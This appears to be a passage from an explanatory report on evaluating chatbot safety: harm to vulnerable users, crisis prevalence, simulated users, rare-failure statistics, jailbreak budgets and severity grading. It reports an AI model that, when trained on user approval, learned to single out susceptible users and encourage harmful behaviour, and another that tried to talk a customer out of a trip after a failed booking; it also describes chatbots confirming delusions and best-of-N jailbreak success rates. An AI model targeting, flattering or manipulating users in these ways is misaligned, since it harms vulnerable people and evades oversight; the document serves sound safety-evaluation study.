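The same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Tips on skipping meals, for instance, are riskier for someone with an eating disorder. Conversation logs often don't show who the user is. Vulnerable people make up a small share of users, so a system can fail them regularly while its average harm rate stays low.

### The same answer for different people

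In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score depends on the reader. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and personal finance, modeled on Reddit posts and containing no personal details. Professionals from both fields then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

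Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again after reading a client's profile. For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health advice but hardly at all for finance.

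Answers for clients with low vulnerability scored as well as before or slightly better, so profiles did not lower scores automatically. But o3 may have marked down any answer to a person with a long list of troubles, whatever the answer said. Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. They take the agreement across the three models as some evidence that the judge is reliable, but this evidence is weak because o3 scored all three, and any bias it had would have affected every score.

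A maker could object that no adviser can account for facts a client withholds. Kempermann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. They asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice, and asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which they would be most likely to mention. The two groups largely agreed. Of the top five facts on each list, an average of 4.5 matched for health and 3.75 for finance.

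The extra facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile. Even a user who volunteers the right information may therefore get advice that looks safer than it is. People may also disclose less in practice than they say they would. But the experiment stopped after one reply, and a chatbot that first asked about savings or medication might do much better over a longer conversation.

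### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The percentages below come from there, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted them into numbers of people based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
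|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, with the share of users counting only explicit signs and the share of messages including implicit ones. Nobody can work out a yearly total from a weekly one alone. If the same 1.2 million people showed suicidal intent every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million, but it would be about 62 million if they were different people each week.

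OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures a lot. Its system can't find a useful share of them without some false alarms, and it can't count people who never mention their distress.

The figures show how many people were at risk, but not how many got a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but did not give the rate before or after. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 42,000 responses a week would still be unsatisfactory. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the number would be 4,200.

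In OpenAI's published test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% before the update. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of failures in real use. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes any such rate uncertain.

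Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at first looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for conversations in which users needed help. Offering outside developers a self-harm filter is not the same as counting how many users need help. A company that hasn't counted these users can't support a claim that they are too rare to matter.

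### People who hand over their judgment

Figures from Anthropic cover a later period and a broader kind of vulnerability. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, or where the person let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

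A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would be 76,000 conversations daily. Both rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of users.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of one of these kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. The average over all conversations therefore depends partly on how many programmers use the product. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for software and 4% for everything else. If software's share rose from 40% to 80%, the average would fall from 2.6% to 1.2%, even though the rate for each group stayed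 the same.

Most of these figures describe potential harm, since deference can be sensible, as it often is with doctors. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs, such as later regret, that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider both rates minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

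Claude itself rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This standard is loose because a rating of "severe" counts as close to a human's "moderate". The rates for severe cases could therefore be quite inaccurate despite this agreement.

Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk also received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but also that some people may really want to defer to the AI. In either case, training models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

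### A model that singled out 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

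When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their background and encouraged them, while still advising the others properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. This was the best strategy in training because it pleased both groups.

An average can easily hide such behavior. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in nine out of ten conversations with a vulnerable group and never with anyone else. If the group accounts for 2% of all conversations, the overall harm rate is 1.8%. If it accounts for 0.07%, the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate is 0.063%. A test whose prompts contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior will measure a harm rate of zero.

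This is roughly what happened when Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved some models' test scores but didn't remove much of the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking setting, a filtered model stopped lying to the customer about a failed booking and instead tried to talk them out of the trip.

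The experiment used small models and artificial users and ratings, so it shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not that any company's product does this. Later events support parts of the argument. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was also trained on users' ratings, but it flattered users in general, which helped OpenAI notice within days. A model that flattered only one user in 1,000 could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The ratings in Anthropic's study are further evidence that real people sometimes reward responses that put them at risk.

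Developers can look for harm without relying on users to report it. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations for failures and their apparent effect on the user. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the failures the judges flagged. To catch behavior that targets particular groups, a developer would also have to compare failure rates between groups, since an overall rate could hide it.

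### How realistic are simulated users?

Researchers often use a language model to play the user because it is cheap and puts nobody at risk. They have compared these simulated users with people most thoroughly in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

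The simulated users were too easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once and rarely lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to act more like the people in the study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but overall it resembled people less. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, probably because those models were bad at following the task.

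The errors can also go in the other direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with simulated users, then gave the tasks to people. With American users, the agent completed 31% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39% of those it had completed in 60% of simulated attempts. The gap between 0% and 31% may be partly due to chance, because the agent had attempted each of those tasks only five times in simulation and might have succeeded at least once in five more attempts.

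The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 20.3 percentage points for the second group and 11.7 for the first. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for the people the agent served worst, at least among the Americans in the study.

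These studies measured completed errands, and their participants were playing assigned roles. The evidence on patients is more limited. A participant in *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, complained that the simulated patient "often felt too easy to work with". *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes communicated more like human patients with depression than larger ones did, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will simulate a patient more realistically.

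The human conversations in these comparisons are often imitations too. PSI-Bench used conversations from actors and paid volunteers. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with trained actors, because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that therapy transcripts are also a poor standard, since people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. It also warns that a model told to play a certain kind of person may produce a stereotype.

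This makes it hard to predict the direction of the error in safety tests. A simulated patient who readily accepts advice makes a chatbot look safer than it is, while one instructed to keep pushing for a harmful answer may make it look more dangerous. Human testers can introduce similar errors. Common Sense Media's testers, posing as teenagers, disclosed their crises explicitly. A real teenager might only hint at one, which would give an alert system less to detect.

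Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and real people for a smaller set of the same tasks. That works for flight bookings, but it would be wrong to recruit suicidal people to test a chatbot that may be unsafe. Conversations that people have agreed to share after a crisis would be a better check, although those who agree may differ from those who don't.

### Whom should a maker protect?

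Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about what a maker owes to a small vulnerable group. The maker could give every user the protection that the most vulnerable user needs, or protect only groups above a certain size. It could also try to detect vulnerability and respond to it.

**Protecting everyone as if they were fragile** means that nobody has to identify themselves as vulnerable. How much this burdens other users depends on the precaution. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to fast safely, and 50 of them have an eating disorder. Refusing to answer might protect some of the 50 but would also turn away the other 9,950. Adding a sentence that advises anyone with a history of eating disorders to see a doctor first would take the others a few seconds to read, but it would probably protect fewer of the 50.

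Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Kempermann and colleagues expect chatbots to become an important source of advice for people who have trouble getting professional help. If the chatbot refuses, these people may have nobody else to ask. Constant caution is also condescending. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system can take away a person's control by replacing that person's values with its own, even if the aim is to help. A chatbot that talks every adult out of a risky career change would do this.

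**Protecting groups above a certain size** resembles the American rule on allergy warnings. For a product with 800 million users, a threshold of 1% would exclude all three of the groups in OpenAI's estimates, while a threshold of 100,000 people would include them all. But on a chatbot with a million users, the same rate of psychosis or mania would affect only 700 people, so a threshold of 100,000 would let small companies ignore them. Lowering the threshold for severe harm, as the allergy rule does, is more sensible than relying on size alone.

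A maker also has to know which users belong to the group it wants to protect. OpenAI's stricter protections for users under 18 restrict many teenagers who would have been fine without them and do nothing for a 30-year-old in crisis. Common Sense Media has asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out. Age is still one of the easier traits to use, since people don't report conditions such as psychosis when they register.

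Detecting which users are vulnerable can, in principle, protect them without restricting everyone else. OpenAI has tested short summaries of safety-relevant context that help ChatGPT interpret sensitive conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved performance in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the added context. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how the chatbot treats an innocent question.

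False alarms are a bigger problem when employees have to act on them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 1.2 million weekly users who show suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 5 million people a week, and only about one in five of them would be showing suicidal intent. If the response is a hotline number, the other 4 million lose very little. If an employee has to read each conversation, and can read 2,500 a week, the company would need about 2,000 employees.

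Such reading also reduces people's privacy. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user planning to harm others, and the reviewers can ban the account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must examine. More reviewers would reduce the delay but expose more private conversations. People who know that an employee or a parent may learn what they wrote could also stop confiding in the chatbot, or lie to it, and then lose the help that detection was supposed to bring.

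A maker can combine these approaches by matching its response to how sure it is that a user is vulnerable. It can give every user a brief warning or ask about their circumstances, since a mistake here does little harm. Alerting a parent or banning an account requires much stronger evidence about that user. Detection will still miss people who reveal nothing, so the answers everyone gets have to be reasonably safe for them too.

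## How rare a failure, and how determined an attacker, should a test allow for?

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably never appear in a test of a few hundred prompts, but a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day will produce it about once a day. Testers can look for such chance failures by running more prompts. Hostile users, by contrast, keep trying until something works, so the result of a test that simulates them depends mainly on the time, skill and number of attempts the tester allows. How far to test in either case depends on how serious the failure would be.

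### What a clean result rules out

A clean result is a test in which the judge sees no harmful output. Suppose a system responds harmfully to a share p of a certain kind of prompt, and a tester sends n such prompts. If the outcomes are independent, so that one response gives no hint about the next, each prompt has a chance of 1 − p of passing, and

probability of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

Kaur applies this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the test finds no harm 59% of the time.

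| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts come back clean | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | About 300,000 |

A tester can also work backward from a clean result to the highest harm rate that is still plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

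highest plausible harm rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives a limit of 0.58%, while the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, for which the limit is 0.14%.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" sounds much more reassuring than "probably fewer than 6 per 1,000", and a maker who publishes only the first leaves readers to work out the second. The limit also covers only prompts chosen the same way as those in the test, so it is a limit under Q, not P.

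Showing that one system is safer than another takes many more prompts than putting an upper limit on one system's harm rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 per system, the tester would miss the improvement more than three quarters of the time.

### A clean result against a single failure

People tend to treat one observed failure as stronger evidence than any number of passes. Kaur shows that whether it is stronger depends on how common failures are. The calculation takes two possible failure rates, one half the other, and gives how much more likely a result is under one than under the other. For a test of 520 prompts, the odds are as follows.

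| Rates compared | A clean result favors | Exactly one failure favors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | The lower rate, by 14 to 1 | The lower rate, by 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | The lower rate, by 1.3 to 1 | The higher rate, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | The lower rate, by 1.03 to 1 | The higher rate, by nearly 2 to 1 |

A clean result is weak evidence when failures are rare, because it is expected, and it becomes more informative as failures become more common. A clean result and a failure carry equal weight when the higher failure rate is about 1 in 750. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence.

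This supports clean results less than it appears to. If the higher rate is above about 1 in 375, a single failure also favors the safer possibility, because the tester would have expected more failures at that rate. Kaur's finding then means only that no failures favors the safer possibility more strongly than one failure does. The higher rate must be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a clean result to outweigh a failure that counts against the system.

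The cautious regulator described earlier begins with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. By the same calculation, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure to choose between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, and about 92,000 to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. A maker who thinks releasing an unsafe model is only twice as bad as delaying a safe one needs 138 and about 13,900 prompts for the same two choices.

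Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the most a tester could run, and concludes that makers need other kinds of evidence for failures too rare to find within that limit. The limit is debatable, since OpenAI has replayed more than a million conversations. But a larger test also produces more false alarms from the judge, and someone has to check them all before calling the result clean.

### Near-duplicate prompts

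Near-duplicates like those in AdvBench reduce the amount of information in a test. To correct for groups of similar prompts, statisticians divide n by a "design effect":

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average group size, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones in groups of ten, and about 153 in groups of 25. With groups of 25, the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.

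Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula for a clean result is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping directly. Either way, the test provides weaker evidence than the raw number of prompts suggests. A tester can estimate ρ if some prompts fail, but a clean result has no variation to measure, so the tester has to assume a value or take one from an earlier test.

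### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

A single pass or failure is a crude measure, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A question it refuses once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than they test.

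They estimate the chance of a harmful output for each query, take the ten highest, and measure how the top of the range rises with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10^5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it keeps shrinking by a sixth with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a pattern like this.

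To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve was too low 72% of the time, and in a safety forecast it is worse to underestimate risk than to overestimate it.

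A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be precise enough for a maker deciding whether to release a model or test it further. A larger limitation is that most of the experiments, to save computing time, measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, although the same information can be conveyed in many ways. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled full answers from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

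The forecasts also show how small chances add up. If n queries have chances p1, p2 and so on, the probability of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If each query has a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in a million queries is 63%. A maker could truthfully say that no single query is dangerous and still expect a failure within a day or two.

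### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer by repeating the same question is slow, because 500 attempts will produce no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a faster method called importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weight each of this version's answers by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

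Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In experiments on small models that anyone can download, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling.

The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. An answer that the unsafe version almost never writes will be missing from the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester also needs access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can't use the method on a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

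Both methods depend on assumptions about the inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the queries after release come from the same distribution, and point out that attackers may adapt. Importance sampling estimates the risk for one exact wording, and a paraphrase can have a very different risk. To address this, the researchers produced 7,725 rewrites of 309 queries and used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were good, but the researchers split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same query probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of questions on a new subject would be a harder test.

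If Q equals P, as in a replay of recent conversations, these methods can extend a test to failures too rare to appear in it. If Q is a list the tester invented, they give a more precise answer about that list.

### Attackers need only one success

A person who wants a harmful answer and gets a refusal can try again. If one try works with probability q, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so

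probability that at least one of k tries works = 1 − (1 − q)^k

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is one minus the chance of the clean result a tester wants, in which every attempt fails, over the same number of attempts.

| Chance that one try works | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
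| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A system that resists 99% of attempts fails against most people who try 100 times. The harm rate per prompt describes the risk from someone who asks once, so it is the wrong measure of hostile use. Testers can also easily change it without changing the system. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, imagine a tester who finds one brilliant jailbreak, stops, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the tester had also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, the rate would be 1%, but an attacker could still use the one that did.

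Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies of a failed prompt will probably fail too, so repetition works less well than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on safety testing, recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting success at several points along the way. Otherwise a tester can stop at whichever number supports the conclusion they prefer.

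Requests also differ in how easily they get past a system's safeguards, and an average compliance rate doesn't show this. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to two systems. System A has a 1% chance of complying with each request on each try. System B always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Both comply with about 1% of requests on the first try. After 100 tries at each request, A will have complied at least once with about 63% of them, while B will still have complied with only 1%.

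The tail-risk experiments had a similar, though less extreme, result. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to predict such increases. They measure how the chance of success varies among requests and summarize the variation in a number, α. The share of requests that still resist after N tries is then roughly

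share resisting after n tries × (n / N)^α

If 60% of requests resist 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 30% will resist 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries at each request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with more tries: against GPT-4.1-mini, one method worked less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The formula assumes that attackers repeat a method without learning from the results, so it may underestimate how often a skilled person would succeed.

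### Stating the attacker's budget

A result against attackers is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker budget, which is the time, attempts, money and skill that the test allows. Ratings for safes state this budget in minutes and tools, and some AI testers have begun to state theirs too. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says this was an increase from minutes to several hours, and that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

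These figures concern "universal" jailbreaks, which Davies defines in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as reusable methods for getting accurate help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges. This is much harder than making a chatbot produce one offensive sentence. Davies also reports that the time needed varied from about 30 minutes to five hours among the latest models of different companies. A model can resist jailbreaks well on the requests its maker worked hardest on but poorly on others, so a maker and a critic can report opposite results for the same model.

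Money is another measure of an attacker's determination. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

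A budget makes disputes about effort easier to settle. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded criminal group. However, that estimate covers finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies one from the internet pays nothing. A complete budget would therefore specify whether the attacker starts from scratch or can use jailbreaks already in circulation.

The number of attempts a test should allow for also depends on what the company does between attempts. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of working and the company bans an account after ten refusals. Someone with one account has about a 10% chance of success, but someone who can open ten accounts gets 100 tries and has about a 63% chance. A test run from a research account that is exempt from bans leaves out this protection, so it overstates the risk from people with few accounts.

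### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers were arguing about unrealistic attackers before chatbots became common. In the 2010s, many of them studied "adversarial examples", which then usually meant photos changed too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that made an image-recognition system get them wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the assumptions behind this work. Well over 50 papers on defenses gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only small changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that restriction and found no convincing example.

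The best-known example is a stop sign that someone alters subtly to make a self-driving car crash. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them over. People who illegally stream boxing matches likewise avoid automatic detection by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since their viewers don't mind visible changes.

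The imagined attackers were unrealistic mainly because they were too restricted, but a company that calls a test unrealistic usually means that the tester was allowed too much. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether the defender can respond, and to give at least one plausible real case. These questions apply equally to both complaints.

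Wang and colleagues, who work at the data and testing company Scale AI, made a similar demand about tests of language models. They argue that a test of a model on its developer's servers should limit the number of attempts, because the developer can ban users and fix weaknesses. They say a test of a model that people can download should assume that attackers will retrain it, which usually removes its safeguards. They also want more tests with long conversations, where defenses against single messages often fail. Realism makes the attacker weaker in the first case and stronger in the other two.

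Wang and colleagues want companies to judge the whole system, including its monitoring, as well as the model's refusals. If a small group of users sends most of the harmful requests, banning that group may prevent more harm than making refusals slightly more reliable. This argument is good when harms build up over many exchanges, as in a spam campaign. They accept that it is weaker where a single response could be catastrophic, because banning the user an hour later doesn't take back the answer.

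For such cases there is a strong argument for testing against a more capable attacker than anyone has yet seen. Attackers improve, copy each other and may have months to work, while a test lasts days or weeks. A more capable attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so if a system survives thorough testing by experts who know how its defenses work, its maker has some reason to expect it to survive amateurs. Experience with image recognition supports this caution. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together showed 18 proposed defenses to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

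The drawback is that a sufficiently powerful attacker always succeeds. The AI Security Institute got past every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have put the strongest and weakest systems in the same category. Kaur explains that such a test is uninformative because its value as evidence depends on how often an attack works on an unsafe system compared with a safe one. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

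| Works on unsafe systems | Works on safe systems | If one attack campaign fails, the odds favor "safe" by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | Nothing (1 to 1) |

All three attacks succeed equally often on unsafe systems, but only the one that usually fails on safe systems is much use for telling the two kinds of system apart. A tester can find out how well an attack does this by trying it on a model known to have the weakness and on one believed not to. Kaur says that companies often build models suitable for this comparison but rarely publish the results. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because an expert who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last response isn't running independent tests.

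An attack that breaks every system can still be important. If all of them give real help with a biological weapon, it's sensible to conclude that none is safe against that attacker, and a maker can't excuse the failure by pointing out that its competitors failed too. But the attack's success alone can't show that one product is safer than another. To compare products, the tester needs to record how much effort each success took, as the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI do.

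### Frequent mild harm and rare grave harm

The right amount of testing depends on severity as well as probability. As with the warning on Fabergé's cologne, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = number of failures × harm per failure

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and in one out of every 1,000 it gives poor shopping advice that costs the user $50. Users would lose $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Suppose the same chatbot could also help someone carry out an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. If such an attack happened once in about 550 years, or once in 200 billion conversations, its expected harm would equal that of the shopping advice.

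The two failures need different tests. A random sample of 3,000 ordinary conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of the bad advice. By the rule of three, ruling out the attack at a rate of 1 in 200 billion would require about 600 billion conversations without a failure. No sample of ordinary use will ever be that large, so a tester has to imitate the attacker and separately estimate how many such people exist. The maker can reasonably say "hardly anyone does that" about the shopping advice if it has counted how many people do, but the same reply is almost no defense for the attack.

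Multiplying harm by probability treats a death as interchangeable with a large number of small losses, which many people reject. It also doesn't account for the fact that a company can refund $50 but can't undo a massacre. Both are reasons to give grave harms more weight than the formula does. But the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the attack would happen once in 55,000 years instead of once in 550, its expected cost falls to about $180,000 a year, and the shopping advice becomes the larger problem. A tester who cites a catastrophe to justify a test should therefore explain how the system's answer would lead to it and what the attacker would still have to do alone.

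Regulators of ordinary products already grade severity. EU guidelines for consumer products sorted injuries into four levels, from those that normally heal completely to death or serious permanent disability, and officials looked up the risk using the level and the probability. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) is meant to continue this approach.

Many AI tests still record only whether a response was harmful. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people grade both prompts and responses as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, at the same level in 36%, and more severe in 3%. A pass-or-fail score would count a response that reduced the severity from high to low as a failure, just like one that increased it.

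A severity scale can also expose a failure that pass-or-fail scoring misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents that looked perfect under pass-or-fail scoring. On a severity scale, one episode (2% of the total) still reached a serious level because the agent caused the harm by another route. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a test that combines text and images, rates the possible consequences of a response from 1 to 10 to find rare but grave events. Averaging these ratings would hide such events, since 999 responses rated 1 and one rated 10 have an average of 1.009.

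Companies do not always say which harms they consider severe. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to show that its models were not capable of dangerous scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers report that it gave examples of severe harm but did not formally define it or classify harms by type or likelihood. They contrast this with medical safety cases, which name specific outcomes for patients. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide where the threshold lies. That is a fair position on who should decide, but a tester still needs a provisional threshold to decide how large a test to run and how much effort to allow the attacker.

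## How should an evaluator choose the inputs and defend the choice?

An evaluator can't test every input, so somebody can always object to the ones chosen. The best defense is to say whom each set of inputs represents, show that such people exist, and decide before the test which results would count as a failure. An evaluator can borrow parts of this approach from several existing tests.

### Prompts written for named users

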